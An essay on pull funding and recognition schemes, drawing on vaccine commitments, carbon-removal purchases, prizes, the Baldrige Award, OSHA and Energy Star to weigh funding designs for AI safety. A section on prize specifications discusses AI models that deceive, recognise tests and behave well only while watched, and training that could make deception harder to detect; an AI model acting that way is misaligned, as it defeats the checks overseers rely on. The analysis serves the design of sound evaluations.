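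Economists call this the hold-up problem. *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2022) shows how a buyer can solve it by committing to a purchase before the company invests. This works only if the company believes the promise, so the buyer has to sign a contract that a court will enforce or give the money to somebody else to hold. A minister's speech is not enough, since the next minister may object to paying $2.50 for something that costs $1 to make.

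The company can also deliver a product that meets the specification but is no use to anyone. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, suggest making users pay part of the price to test whether they want the product. They think this matters most for products that are far from existing, because the buyer cannot describe those well in advance.

### The pneumococcal vaccine

Pneumococcus is a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. In 2007 the World Health Organization estimated that pneumococcus killed more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. That year Italy, Britain, Canada, Russia, Norway and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to help buy a vaccine for poor countries, and the World Bank agreed to hold the donors' payments.

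Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries, launched the programme in 2009. A manufacturer had to promise a fixed number of doses every year for ten years, at no more than $3.50 each. In return it got a share of the $1.5 billion equal to its share of a target of 200 million doses a year. Gavi paid this out as an extra $3.50 on each of the company's early doses. A company that promised 50 million doses a year, for example, earned a quarter of the fund, or $375 million. The table shows its income over the ten years if it charged the maximum price.

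| Doses | Number, millions | Price per dose | Income, $ millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the top-up | 107 | $7.00 | 750 |
| Without the top-up | 393 | $3.50 | 1,375 |
| All | 500 | $4.25 on average | 2,125 |

The top-up raised the company's income by about a fifth, and the money came early, when the company had a factory to pay for. Tying the top-up to a yearly quantity was important because, as Kremer and colleagues show, a company with no competitors could build a small factory under a plain subsidy per dose and still collect the whole fund, only more slowly.

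GSK and Pfizer signed the first contracts in 2010, each for 30 million doses a year. Supply to the 73 eligible countries rose from 3 million doses that year to 150 million in 2017, according to the final evaluation, Gavi's *Mécanisme pilote de garantie de marché du vaccin conjugué contre le pneumocoque* (2021). Precision Vaccinations (2021) reports that the programme bought 139 million doses in 2020, 14% fewer than the year before.

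Kremer and colleagues estimate that the vaccine saved 700,000 lives, but the commitment can be credited only with the lives of children who would otherwise have got the vaccine later or never. The economists say they lack a valid comparison for estimating that number. Their best available comparison is the vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. Gavi supported it over a similar period without a commitment, and its coverage in Gavi's countries took almost five years longer than the pneumococcal vaccine's to catch up with the rest of the world. If the pneumococcal vaccine had spread at the rotavirus rate, 67 million fewer infants would have received it.

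I would treat the 67 million as a rough guide. It rests on one other vaccine, and the 2021 evaluators thought demand for the pneumococcal vaccine might well have been high anyway, because the disease kills so many children. Kremer, Levin and Snyder also helped design the programme they were assessing. *Unjournal Evals*, a set of signed reviews of their paper, calls robustness checks on the estimates an obvious next step. Still, as the economists argue, the vaccine did so much good for its price that even a small chance of having sped it up would justify the commitment.

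### More factories, but no new inventions

Kremer and Rachel Glennerster first proposed such commitments in 2004 to encourage research on diseases like malaria, which had no good vaccine. The pneumococcal programme did not test whether commitments encourage such research, because one vaccine had been on sale since 2000 and versions covering the strains common in poor countries were already in late trials. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) therefore argues in its *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020) that poor countries lacked the vaccine because of its price, not because of a lack of research.

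The evaluators largely agree. They found no evidence that the commitment sped up research on new vaccines, and manufacturers did not claim that it had. It did encourage GSK and Pfizer to develop vials holding four doses, which cut costs and made it easier to increase supply. The two companies also invested about $500 million in production, although they had planned at least part of this before the launch. Advocates sometimes claim more, as when Pinsent (2024) writes in *How to start an advance market commitment (AMC)* that the commitment sped up the vaccine's development and distribution by around five years. The rotavirus comparison gives some support to the claim about distribution, but the evaluators' findings do not support the claim about development.

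MSF also objects to the price. By 2020, 82% of the fund had gone to Pfizer and GSK, whose prices had fallen only about 15% in a decade. Kremer and colleagues accept that at least one of the two would probably have taken part for less. But they point out that the designers did not know the lowest acceptable price, and that leaving children without a vaccine by offering too little would be much worse than wasting some money by offering too much. They calculate that $3.50 was a better offer than $2 if there was even a 4% risk that the companies would refuse the lower price, though they note that the exact percentage depends on what else the savings could buy.

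Demand was also hard to forecast. MSF says early forecasts were too low, so the companies built too little capacity and 23 countries had to delay introducing the vaccine. The evaluators say Gavi's forecasts were persistently too high, so manufacturers had to pay to store unsold stock and came to distrust later forecasts. The two complaints may apply to different years. Forecasting errors in either direction do more harm here than in ordinary buying, because a purchase commitment relies on the supplier's confidence in future sales.

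The donors kept part of the fund for later entrants. The Serum Institute of India, whose vaccine was much cheaper, entered in 2020, five years later than planned, and was awarded $75 million. Two days after it signed, the donors moved the remaining money to a fund for COVID-19 vaccines (Usher, 2020, *Billion-dollar pneumonia vaccine fund closes after first non-Western firm wins tender*). Health Policy Watch puts the transfer at $177.5 million. The signed contracts continued, and the pandemic was a good reason to want the money. But a company still developing a fourth vaccine would have learned that donors can withdraw money reserved for later entrants before they enter.

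### Operation Warp Speed

Operation Warp Speed combined purchase guarantees for COVID-19 vaccines with other support. The Congressional Research Service's *Operation Warp Speed Contracts for COVID-19 Vaccines and Ancillary Vaccination Materials* lists six vaccines supported through research funding, factory funding, advance purchases, or some mixture of these.

Pfizer's contract came closest to a pure purchase guarantee. In July 2020 the government agreed to pay $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, about $20 each. Pfizer would deliver them only if the FDA authorised or licensed the vaccine after a large trial, according to the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *BARDA, DoD engage Pfizer for millions of COVID-19 vaccine doses*. Pfizer chose to pay for its own trials and manufacturing, according to BioPharma Dive. Moderna received both nearly $1 billion in federal development money and a purchase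 order. The FDA authorised the two vaccines a week apart in December 2020.

Moderna's research money was not necessarily wasted. Pfizer had annual revenue of about $50 billion and could afford to lose its investment, while Moderna had never brought a product to market. Pfizer's partner, BioNTech, also had a grant of up to €375 million from the German government, so their vaccine had some push funding too.

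The effect of the guarantees is hard to separate from that of other help. Companies overlapped trial phases that they would normally run one after another, according to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), and federal agencies helped them with manufacturing problems. In June 2020, the FDA published its standard that a vaccine should prevent disease, or make it less severe, in at least half of the people who receive it. Decades of publicly funded research had already produced much of the technology. Governments everywhere wanted a vaccine, so companies could expect to find buyers even without a contract. The guarantees probably helped most by persuading companies to manufacture before they had trial results, which saved months once the results were good.

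### The anthrax vaccine that never arrived

Sixteen years earlier, the United States had tried a purchase guarantee under which it paid almost nothing until the supplier delivered a vaccine. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, Congress created Project BioShield, with $5.6 billion to spend over ten years on drugs and vaccines against biological and other attacks. Congress set the money aside in advance to reassure companies that the market would not disappear in later budgets.

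In November 2004 the health department promised VaxGen, a small Californian company, $877.5 million for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases had already given the company development contracts worth roughly $100 million in 2002 and 2003. But VaxGen had to deliver the first 25 million doses within two years under the purchase contract, and would receive almost nothing before then. The vaccine proved unstable in storage, the FDA held up a trial, and the department cancelled the contract in December 2006.

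The GAO reviewed the failure in 2007 and concluded that the department had awarded the contract while the vaccine was at a very early stage, and that VaxGen had taken unrealistic risks by accepting the terms. Important requirements were also unclear at the start, including what evidence the FDA would want before allowing emergency use.

Pfizer's contract had similar payment terms, so those terms alone cannot explain VaxGen's failure. Unlike Pfizer, VaxGen could not afford two years of setbacks. The government bought no doses from VaxGen, which is how pull funding is supposed to protect the taxpayer. But it had spent the development money, lost two years and still had no new vaccine. The month the contract was cancelled, Congress created BARDA, an agency that could pay for late-stage development and for progress along the way. BARDA later managed many of the Warp Speed contracts.

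Kremer and colleagues believe commitments for distant targets might bring larger benefits than the pneumococcal commitment did. VaxGen's experience suggests that small companies could use such a commitment only if someone kept funding development until the first sale. The economists intended pull funding to supplement research grants, not replace them.

### Carbon removal

Frontier, a group of corporate buyers formed in 2022, tests purchase guarantees on a more distant target. It is unrelated to frontier AI, although Anthropic is among its newer buyers. Its members promised to spend $925 million on removing carbon dioxide from the air and storing it permanently. Pinsent says buyers had spent only $30 million on such removal before then, so most of the removal Frontier pays for probably would not have happened without such a buyer.

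By October 2026 Frontier had contracted to buy 1,835,427 tons of carbon removal for $679 million, or about $370 a ton, according to Frontier's *Progress*. Suppliers had delivered 91,837 tons, 5% of the total. Deliveries are growing, from about 23,000 tons in 2025 to a forecast of more than 50,000 in 2026. Many contracts have years left to run, so the low figure does not prove failure. But Frontier warns that suppliers may never deliver some of the tons, and the purchases have not yet shown that anyone can remove carbon cheaply on a large scale.

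Frontier pays young companies in advance for small quantities and signs larger contracts, called offtakes, that pay only for delivered tons. Frontier reports that offtakes made up $254 million of the $264 million it contracted in 2025. Offtakes protect the buyers if a project fails, and the advance payments help companies survive long enough to sign one.

Finding buyers after Frontier stops is a harder problem. The pneumococcal vaccine had willing governments and an existing aid agency behind it, while hardly anyone needs carbon removal for its own sake. Frontier raised its total commitment to $1.8 billion in *$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth* (2026), but said it would concentrate on 10 to 15 projects, each of which must have a plausible route to long-term demand from government policy. Regulation or public money may be needed to sustain a market after a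 purchase commitment has started it.

The purchases also helped create ways of measuring removal. Frontier says that independent registries and rules for permanent removal did not exist in 2022 and now cover all the main methods. Carbon removal already had an agreed unit, the ton of carbon dioxide, before there were agreed ways to measure it. AI safety has no such unit, so a purchase commitment might not lead to ways of measuring it as it did for carbon removal.

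### Prizes with and without a finish line

In 2004 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could cross 142 miles of desert. Deciding whether a vehicle had finished would not require a panel of experts. The best entrant covered a little over seven miles. DARPA doubled the prize, and in October 2005 five vehicles completed a 132-mile course. Stanford University's vehicle finished first, in just under seven hours. Teams received the route only two hours before the start, so they could not program a vehicle for that particular course.

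Leaders of the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon teams went on to build Google's self-driving car project, which became Waymo. The contests clearly brought talented people together and showed investors that self-driving cars were possible. Crediting a $2 million prize with today's driverless taxis would overstate its role, since universities had worked on the problem for decades and companies later spent billions on it. DARPA also gave some teams up to $1 million each before its third contest, held on city streets in 2007.

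The XPRIZE Foundation, which runs large technology contests, had much more trouble with Feed the Next Billion, a $15 million competition. It asked teams to make a substitute for chicken breast or fish that matched or beat the real thing on qualities including taste, texture, nutrition and environmental impact. The judges awarded no grand prize, saying no team had met the standard. Critics say the organisers changed the rules partway through, and that several teams met the measurable requirements but lost on subjective judgement.

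Judges should be free to withhold a prize, as DARPA did in 2004. But a DARPA team could see for itself that its car had stopped after seven miles, whereas a food team could not know beforehand how a panel would weigh texture against environmental impact. Investors will put less money into a contest whose result depends on that kind of judgement, and the organiser's next contest will be less credible.

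*Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (2012), by Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, is the best source of evidence beyond single contests. It examines the yearly competitions for farm machinery that the Royal Agricultural Society of England held from 1839 to 1939. Organisers tend to offer prizes in fields that are already advancing, so a simple comparison of prizes and patents would be misleading. For part of the period, however, the society rotated the prize categories on a fixed schedule, regardless of what was fashionable. The economists found that prizes attracted many more entries and that the quality of patents in the same fields rose, especially under the rotation. They also concluded that inventors had not merely switched from other work.

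Medals had more effect than cash. A manufacturer could use a gold medal to sell machines for years, so the medal was probably worth more than the money attached to it. Farmers could also see for themselves whether a machine worked. A medal for AI safety would have less commercial value if customers could not tell, or did not care, what it certified.

### What the losers spend

Supporters of prizes often point to how much the competitors spend. The first XPRIZE offered $10 million for a private spacecraft that could carry people, and 26 teams spent more than $100 million trying to win it. The sponsor thus appears to have bought $10 of research for every dollar of prize money.

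But the $100 million is also what society spent to get the result. The prize only moves money from the sponsor to the winner, whereas the teams used up engineers' time and materials that could have gone elsewhere. If the winning spacecraft was worth $60 million to society and the losers' work was worth nothing, society lost $40 million on the contest, even though it looked like a bargain to the sponsor. If the losers trained engineers or developed parts that others later used, as some probably did, the contest may have been well worth it.

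Some duplication is useful because it raises the chance that at least one team succeeds. If each team has an independent 20% chance, five teams raise that figure to 67%, but the twentieth team adds only 0.3 percentage points. A prize does not by itself limit entry to five teams, because each team considers only its own chance of winning.

AI safety has relatively few experienced researchers, so the field could lose a lot when teams compete for a prize and don't win. A $100 million prize that drew 20 groups of these researchers to the same problem for two years might set back work on every other problem. It would do less damage if it attracted people from outside the field, such as mathematicians or computer security engineers. Supporters of prizes claim that attracting outsiders is their main advantage.

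### The 2026 proposals

Most recent proposals for pull funding in AI safety are aimed at donors rather than governments. Shares in AI companies have made some people very rich, and Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. By one count, only 30 to 60 people worldwide do serious grantmaking for AI safety. Supporters argue that pull funding lets a donor spend a large sum with fewer staff, by naming a result and paying whoever achieves it.

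The proposals include a prize of $100 million or more, smaller bounties of $50,000 to $500,000 for specific technical results, and purchase commitments for safety tools. Under one of these commitments, donors would top up the price when AI developers bought products such as auditing services, secure computing clusters, or software for examining how a model reaches its answers. An earlier version of the idea appeared in 2024, when a commenter on Pinsent's post said a group was considering a commitment to buy "AI safety credits". Carbon credits work because each represents a ton of emissions, but nobody has proposed a convincing unit for safety.

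I am not convinced that pull funding needs much less labour. The same scarce experts have to write the specification and judge the results. The pneumococcal commitment took six years to get from Kremer and Glennerster's proposal to its first contracts, even though doctors already knew how to test the product. An AI specification that took six years to write would describe models that nobody uses any more.

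One proposal would pay for any measure that, by independent forecasters' estimates, reduces the risk of model theft. Without a technical specification, the funder could reward ideas it did not foresee. But nobody would soon observe how many thefts a measure prevented, so the forecasters could not learn whether they were right. The payment would depend on expert opinion, as in the food contest, and teams would have a reason to work on persuading the forecasters.

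Another criticism is that pull funding suits only well-defined problems, and AI systems can increasingly work on those without a prize. Supporters reply that AI is best at problems where it can measure small improvements, while a prize can reward solving a problem that nobody knows how to approach. Both sides may be partly right. If AI makes a result cheap, a fixed prize set a year earlier will overpay. To avoid this, a funder could start with a small prize and raise it every month until somebody claimed it. Competitors might wait for a bigger prize, but they would risk a rival claiming it first.

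Arbel models his AI Safety Charter on Warp Speed, but the charter lacks the features that made Pfizer's contract useful. It promises no price or quantity, and it has no equivalent of FDA authorisation, which determined whether Pfizer would be paid.

### Two specifications

The table gives invented specifications for two targets a funder might want. The first is a limit on how much data can leave a research cluster, the linked computers on which a developer trains and studies its models. Such a limit would slow down anyone trying to steal a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. The second is a model that does not deceive people.

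| Clause | Limit on outgoing data | Model that does not deceive |
|---|---|---|
| Product | A gateway that controls all traffic leaving the cluster | A model at least as capable as a named existing one |
| Required property | At most 1 gigabyte leaves in any 24 hours, whatever the software inside does | The model never tries to make anyone believe what it considers false |
| Evidence | A mathematical proof about the installed program, which a public proof checker accepts | No deception in 100,000 test conversations |
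| Outside attack | Three teams get the code and 60 days to exceed the limit | Three teams get 60 days to catch the model deceiving |
| Exceptions | A published list of assumptions about the hardware | Fiction, games and honest mistakes |
| Payment | $20 million on acceptance, plus $500,000 for each of the first 40 installations | The same, for the first 40 customers |

A competitor for the first prize can tell whether it has won, because the proof checker either accepts or rejects the proof, and an attacking team either gets more than a gigabyte out in a day or doesn't. At a gigabyte a day, a thief would need 1,000 days to copy a terabyte of weights, or 250 days if they were compressed to a quarter of their size, which still leaves time to notice. A gigabyte holds well over 100 million words, which is probably plenty for a research cluster's daily text output but far too little for a popular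 public service.

The work looks feasible at this price. In 2009 Klein and colleagues described a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, did what its specification required. seL4 had about 8,700 lines of code. The proof took about 20 person-years, including the development of tools. A program that only counts and blocks outgoing data might be smaller.

This specification also has weaknesses. The proof does not cover an employee who walks out with a disk, or a second cable that bypasses the gateway, so the funder should pay for an installation only after an inspector has checked for other exits. Some of the money could go to work that developers would do anyway, because Anthropic said in 2025 that it had already begun limiting outgoing traffic to protect its weights. The prize would have to buy something extra, such as the proof and the right of other developers to use the design.

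The second specification fails because judges could not reliably test for the property it requires. To show that a model tried to make somebody believe what it considered false, a judge would need to know what the model considered true, and researchers have no generally accepted way to measure that. Checking only for false statements would not work, because an honest model makes mistakes and a deceptive one can mislead people with carefully chosen true statements. People would also argue over the exceptions, for example when a model lies in a business simulation without having been told whether it is a game.

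Even if the judges agreed on all this, the evidence would still be weak, because a model that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over. If 20 teams enter, ten with honest models and ten with deceptive ones, and nine of the deceptive models recognise the test, then 19 models pass and nine of them, or 47%, are deceptive. More test conversations of the same kind would not change this.

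Even if the model could not recognise tests, 100,000 conversations without deception would show only that the true rate was probably below 3 in 100,000. A service with 100 million conversations a day could still have up to 3,000 deceptive ones a day. The outside attackers do not help much either, because their failure to find deception is most of the evidence here, whereas for the gateway they supplement a proof.

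The payment might make matters worse. A developer could train many versions of its model and submit whichever passed, or train directly against examples of the test. Either method could produce a model better at hiding deception. Vaccine companies have no equivalent method, because they cannot alter the virus to make their trials succeed.

A funder concerned about deception in AI models could offer a prize for methods of detecting it. The organisers would train some models to have hidden aims, leave others unchanged, and ask teams to identify the altered models and their aims. The organisers would know the answers, so judging would be fairly simple. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* describes a small exercise like this that Anthropic researchers ran in 2025. Three of four teams found the hidden aim, and the fourth had less access to the model and its training data. A method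 that finds planted deception might still miss deception that arises by itself, so the prize should pay for the detection method without certifying any model as honest.

### Who would compete

A $100 million prize equals about 13 hours of Anthropic's revenue at its rate for July to September 2026. The largest developers would have little financial reason to change their plans for it, although they might want the publicity. University groups and small security companies would care much more about the money but, like VaxGen, may run out of cash before they finish. For them, a funder would do better to pay promising teams part of the money in advance, as DARPA did in its third contest.

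The top-up for installations raises a different problem, which is how much of the price the AI developer should pay. Kremer and colleagues want users to pay part of the price, so that money does not go to products nobody needs. But a developer will pay no more for a gateway than it expects to save by preventing theft, and much of the harm from stolen weights would fall on other people. Even a good gateway will therefore go unused if the developer's share is too high, while a developer that pays nothing may accept the equipment and never switch it on. The contract could ask the developer for a small payment and spread the top-up over several years, paying each part only after an inspection shows that the gateway is still running.

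## Public recognition: awards, ratings and labels

Medals cost very little to give, unlike prize funds and purchase commitments, which need a sponsor with money. In the English farm machinery contests, medals had more effect than cash because they helped manufacturers sell machines. The American government has since tried to use recognition in the same way, with awards for good management, flags for safe workplaces and labels for efficient appliances. Arbel claims that status motivates companies at least as strongly as money does, and that its effects tend to outlast the programme that started them.

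### How recognition works

An award, rating or label benefits a company by changing how other people treat it. Customers may choose it over a rival, good engineers may want to work there, insurers may charge it less, and executives elsewhere may respect it more. But they will do this only if they believe the recognition distinguishes careful companies from careless ones.

Economists call such an award a signal. It works when a careful company can earn it cheaply and a careless one can't. Suppose a safety label brings 10 in extra profit, and passing the test would cost a careful company 4 and a careless one 15. Only the careful company applies, so customers can tell which company is careful. If the label requires only a signed form that costs 1 to prepare, both companies apply and customers learn nothing. Once customers realise this, the label no longer brings the extra profit, and the careful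 company has less reason to keep spending on safety.

Customers also have to care about safety. In 1956 Ford advertised the safety of its cars and offered seat belts for an extra $9, but the campaign gave it no advantage over Chevrolet. Henry Ford II reportedly complained that "McNamara is selling safety, but Chevrolet is selling cars", referring to the executive behind the campaign. Volvo, by contrast, built one of the best-known brands in the industry on safety.

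Two companies are not much evidence, and their experiences don't really conflict. Ford had to please millions of buyers, while Volvo was much smaller and could do well with the minority who cared about safety. Buyers in 1956 also had no independent ratings, so they had to rely on Ford's own claims about safety.

### The Baldrige Award and the 820 to 1 ratio

Congress created the Malcolm Baldrige National Quality Award in 1987, when American companies were losing markets to foreign competitors. Applicants use the Baldrige Criteria, a detailed management guide, to describe how they run their organisation. Trained volunteers assess the answers and send comments, and the president presents the award. Arbel's main evidence that the award works is an estimate that its benefits were about 820 times its costs, a figure NIST's *Baldrige Program Impacts* still displays.

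The estimate comes from Link and Scott (2011), in *Economic Evaluation of the Baldrige Performance Excellence Program*, a study for NIST, which runs the award. They sent an online survey to all 273 organisations that had applied from 2007 to 2010, and 45 answered at least part of it. The table shows the three benefits they counted. All amounts include interest at 7% a year up to 2010.

| Benefit | Total for the 45, $ billions | Ratio for all applicants, adding each benefit in turn |
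|---|---|---|
| Money saved by not having to develop similar expertise alone | 0.7 | 3 to 1 |
| Extra value to customers beyond the price they paid | 26.2 | 107 to 1 |
| Extra profit | 178.6 | 820 to 1 |

Running the programme since 1988 had cost $465 million, and the 45 organisations had spent another $120 million applying. Dividing their $205 billion of benefits by the combined cost gives a benefit-to-cost ratio of 351 to 1. To cover all 273 applicants, Link and Scott multiplied the benefits and the application costs by 3.563, because the whole group's sales were 3.563 times those of the 45. The cost of running the programme stayed the same, so the ratio rose to 820 to 1.

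Most of the ratio depends on one hypothetical question. Managers had to estimate how much lower their annual earnings would have been, as a percentage of sales, if they had tried to improve without the Criteria, which nobody can observe. The smallest choice above 0% was "5%-10%", so a manager who thought the answer was 2% had to write it in under "other". Many companies' entire profit is less than 10% of their sales. Some of the extra profit may also come from taking customers away from competitors, which benefits the country much less than the company.

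A more serious weakness is that the large extra profits from 1991 to 1995 probably come from one very large company, or a few companies, that applied in 1991. Extra profit jumps from $58.5 million in 1990 to $17.3 billion in 1991, falls steadily to $3.5 billion in 1995, and then drops to $6 million. Link and Scott assumed that extra profit begins in the year an organisation applies and shrinks to nothing over five years. Under that assumption, a starting amount of $17.25 billion in 1991 would produce this jump and decline.

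That group accounts for about 84% of the measured benefits. Without it, the ratio for the 45 organisations falls from 351 to 58, and the headline ratio falls from 820 to about 135 if the multiplier stays the same. The headline ratio may therefore depend mostly on one manager's guess about events twenty years earlier.

Self-selection probably pushes the ratio up too. Organisations that expect to benefit are more likely to apply, and satisfied applicants are more likely to answer a survey from the programme's own office. Multiplying by 3.563 assumes that the 228 organisations that did not answer gained as much for their size. The published version, *On the social value of quality* (Link and Scott, 2012), gives a range of 351 to 820, but the lower figure still depends on the same answers about profit.

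Link and Scott reply that their method is conservative because it counts all the programme's costs but leaves out the many firms that use the Criteria without applying. This is a fair point. Even 3 to 1 would be a good return on public money, although that figure also relies on what applicants said.

But the study's questions covered what organisations would have lost without the Criteria and the examiners' comments, so it did not measure prestige. A company can use the Criteria without seeking an award. Arbel says the gains came mainly from improvements that firms made in pursuit of recognition, but the survey questions do not separate the effect of wanting recognition from the effect of useful advice. On this evidence, a good public guide to AI safety practices might be more valuable than an award.

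Application numbers don't support the idea that prestige lasts, either. Applications peaked at 106 in 1991, fell to 26 in 1997, and recovered after the programme admitted schools and hospitals. Manufacturers, whose struggles had prompted the award, sent 45 applications in 1990 and three in 2010. Some may have learned what they needed and moved on, but competition for the honour no longer motivated them.

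### Safe workplaces, or workplaces that were already safe?

OSHA, the American workplace safety agency, started its Voluntary Protection Programs in 1982. To join, a workplace must have a thorough system for managing safety, which OSHA staff check during a visit of about four days. Members get a flag and a place on OSHA's website. Besides this recognition, they are exempt from routine inspections.

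Arbel reports that members have injury rates about 50% below their industries' averages. OSHA's *Annual Evaluation of Calendar Year 2024 Injury and Illness Rates* gives a figure of 53% for the 1,006 members outside construction. OSHA's *Success Stories* credits participation with improving safety.

However, OSHA tells workplaces applying for its top level that they must already have injury rates below the industry average. Suppose all the workplaces in an industry are the same size. Half have 2 injuries a year per 100 workers and half have 6, so the average is 4. If the programme admits only the safer half, its members are 50% below average on the day they join, before the programme has prevented any injuries. OSHA's estimate that members "avoided" 3,605 injuries in 2024 has the same flaw, because it also compares members with industry averages.

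GAO's *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009) states that applicants must have had a below-average injury rate in one of the previous three years. A small workplace could meet this rule by luck. In an industry that averages 3 injuries per 100 workers a year, a workplace with 50 workers and an ordinary injury risk would expect 1.5 injuries a year. It would have one or none in about 56% of years, so its chance of beating the average at least once in three years is about 91%. It would still have to pass the rest of the review. Such luck wouldn't last after a workplace joined, so it can't explain a gap in injury rates that persists for years, but lasting differences between workplaces can.

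The GAO found that OSHA had never compared members with similar workplaces outside the programme. OSHA had paid for a Gallup survey, but only 34% of members completed it and nobody checked their answers. The injury rates were also unreliable. At 35% of the sampled sites with data, the reported rate differed from the rate in OSHA's own review. One site reported no injuries for a period in which OSHA found a rate of 1.7. Some workers told the GAO that managers used the programme's requirements to pressure them not to report injuries.

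OSHA was also slow to take the honour away. Between January 2003 and August 2008, workers died at 30 member sites. Five withdrew from the programme, OSHA put five on conditional status for a year, and it had not finished reviewing three. The other 17 stayed in the programme pending their next regular review, which could be years away. One site had three separate deaths. Another kept its place at the programme's highest level after inspectors found seven serious violations connected with a death. A death does not always mean a workplace's safety system is bad, but the programme's files contained no record of how staff had decided whether sites should stay.

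The agency had its own reason to be lenient. It set recruitment targets for its regional offices, and membership doubled in five years. Offices trying to meet those targets had little reason to expel existing members.

After the review, the Department of Labor announced that OSHA would fix the problems and evaluate the programme, but OSHA's 2024 figures still rely on the comparison with industry averages. When more workplaces qualify than OSHA has staff to visit, it could run a better test by choosing the order of visits at random and comparing the workplaces it admits first with those still waiting. The programme may well prevent some injuries, but the 50% figure cannot show how many.

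### Labels for products that did not exist

Energy Star, the label behind the appliance rebates, shows how easily companies can get recognition when nobody checks their claims. GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) describes an investigation for the Senate in which investigators set up four fake manufacturers and applied for the label on 20 imaginary products, with invented efficiency figures good enough to qualify. Energy Star approved 15 of them, rejected two and had not answered about the other three when the investigation ended. The approved products included a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator and a computer monitor that was approved within 30 minutes. Real businesses then contacted two of the fake manufacturers, hoping to buy from them.

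For most products, the programme accepted the manufacturer's figures without checking them. It required independent verification for only four of the 20. For two of those four, a particular firm chosen by Energy Star had to do the verification, and the GAO judged that the controls worked for those two.

The investigation showed that fraud was easy but did not establish how common it was. It did not examine the programme's checks on products already in shops, and Architect Magazine reported that a recent audit had found 98% of labelled products met the requirements. Competitors also provided a check, because any manufacturer can buy a rival's refrigerator, measure its electricity use and complain, as competitors of the Korean company LG did in 2008.

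Energy Star announced stricter rules within weeks. According to the Congressional Research Service's *ENERGY STAR Program*, every product since 2011 has needed third-party certification and testing in a government-recognised laboratory. The certifiers also retest a share of the models each year. A manufacturer can dispute a failed test, but if it loses, Energy Star removes the product from the programme and adds it to a public list of disqualified products, which goes back to 2010.

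Arbel's claim that companies cannot reliably fake prestige is reasonable when the people giving recognition can check the achievement themselves, as mathematicians can check a proof. It was wrong about Energy Star in 2010 and at least partly wrong about OSHA's programme, because both relied largely on applicants' own claims.

### The chemical industry's own code

An industry can also award itself recognition. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most people polled did not distinguish one chemical company from another. In 1989 the industry's American trade association launched Responsible Care, a code with more than 100 management practices, and required every member to adopt it. Nash observes that trade associations impose environmental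 codes only in industries that the public distrusts or considers inherently unsafe, and AI could be such an industry.

According to King and Lenox in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, the code demanded little. Companies set their own targets and assessed their own progress, and the chief executive signed the result. A company could satisfy a requirement to reduce waste by using less office paper. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and it had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

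King and Lenox worried that such a code could work as a smoke screen. Without a code, companies would respond to public pressure in different ways, and outsiders could learn something from the differences. Once every company displays the same code, a careless company looks like a careful one, so careless companies have the most to gain from joining.

Their statistical results are suggestive but uncertain. In one calculation, members reduced pollution more slowly than non-members. In another, which allowed for lasting differences between plants, there was no clear effect. The first result could mean that the code made companies complacent, or that companies with stubborn pollution problems were more likely to join.

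Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to separate these explanations with data on 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. A firm joins as a whole, but each of its plants pollutes separately. Local politics in New Jersey, for example, might persuade a firm to join without directly changing emissions at its Louisiana plant. For each plant, they therefore used the circumstances of the firm's other plants to predict whether the firm would join, then tested whether membership predicted this way changed the plant's pollution.

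The programme did not reduce pollution per employee. In several calculations, membership raised air pollution, weighted by toxicity, by 7% to 9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. That would cancel more than a year of the industry's average improvement. The method would give misleading results if a firm's plants shared cleaner technology, and employment is only a rough measure of output. Still, the two studies contain no evidence that the programme reduced pollution during these years. It had no outside certification until 2002, so the studies do not show whether a stricter version works better.

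### Crash tests

Crash-test ratings avoid most of these problems. The American government has published crash-test results for new cars since the late 1970s, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit funded by car insurers, has rated cars since the 1990s. IIHS normally buys its test cars from dealers, so manufacturers cannot send it cars strengthened for the test. It publishes bad results as well as good ones. Companies do not apply for ratings and cannot escape bad ones by leaving the programme.

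The insurers who pay for the tests also lose money when cars injure people, so they have a reason to want accurate ratings. IIHS reports that drivers of cars it rated good in a frontal crash test were 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars it rated poor. This links the ratings to deaths in real crashes, although part of the difference may be because careful drivers choose better cars.

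Even these ratings encourage manufacturers to design for the test. In 2012 IIHS introduced a harder test, in which only the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier. Manufacturers strengthened their cars, and ratings improved. In 2016 IIHS ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small sport utility vehicles that all had good ratings for the driver's side. Only one gave good protection. IIHS then began rating the passenger's side, which gave manufacturers a reason to strengthen it.

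An AI assessor could copy two of these methods. It could use an ordinary paid account to test the model that customers get, and it could regularly add tests that developers had not seen. But an AI model, unlike a car, might recognise a test and behave better during it. The assessor also couldn't use an ordinary account to learn how a developer protects its unreleased models.

### The nuclear industry's inspectors

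Customers can't see a nuclear plant's internal practices either, but the nuclear industry's own institute seems to have done much better than the chemical association. American nuclear companies created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years, including experienced staff from other companies' plants. The team watches people work, interviews them and grades the plant.

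INPO keeps the grades from the public, but the chief executives see them at a meeting with their peers, which embarrasses those whose plants do badly. The grades also affect how much a plant pays the industry's shared insurer, which covers the damage after an accident. The member companies fund both INPO and the insurer, so they pay for their own assessment. But each company knows that an accident at another company's plant could lead to new restrictions or higher insurance costs for everybody.

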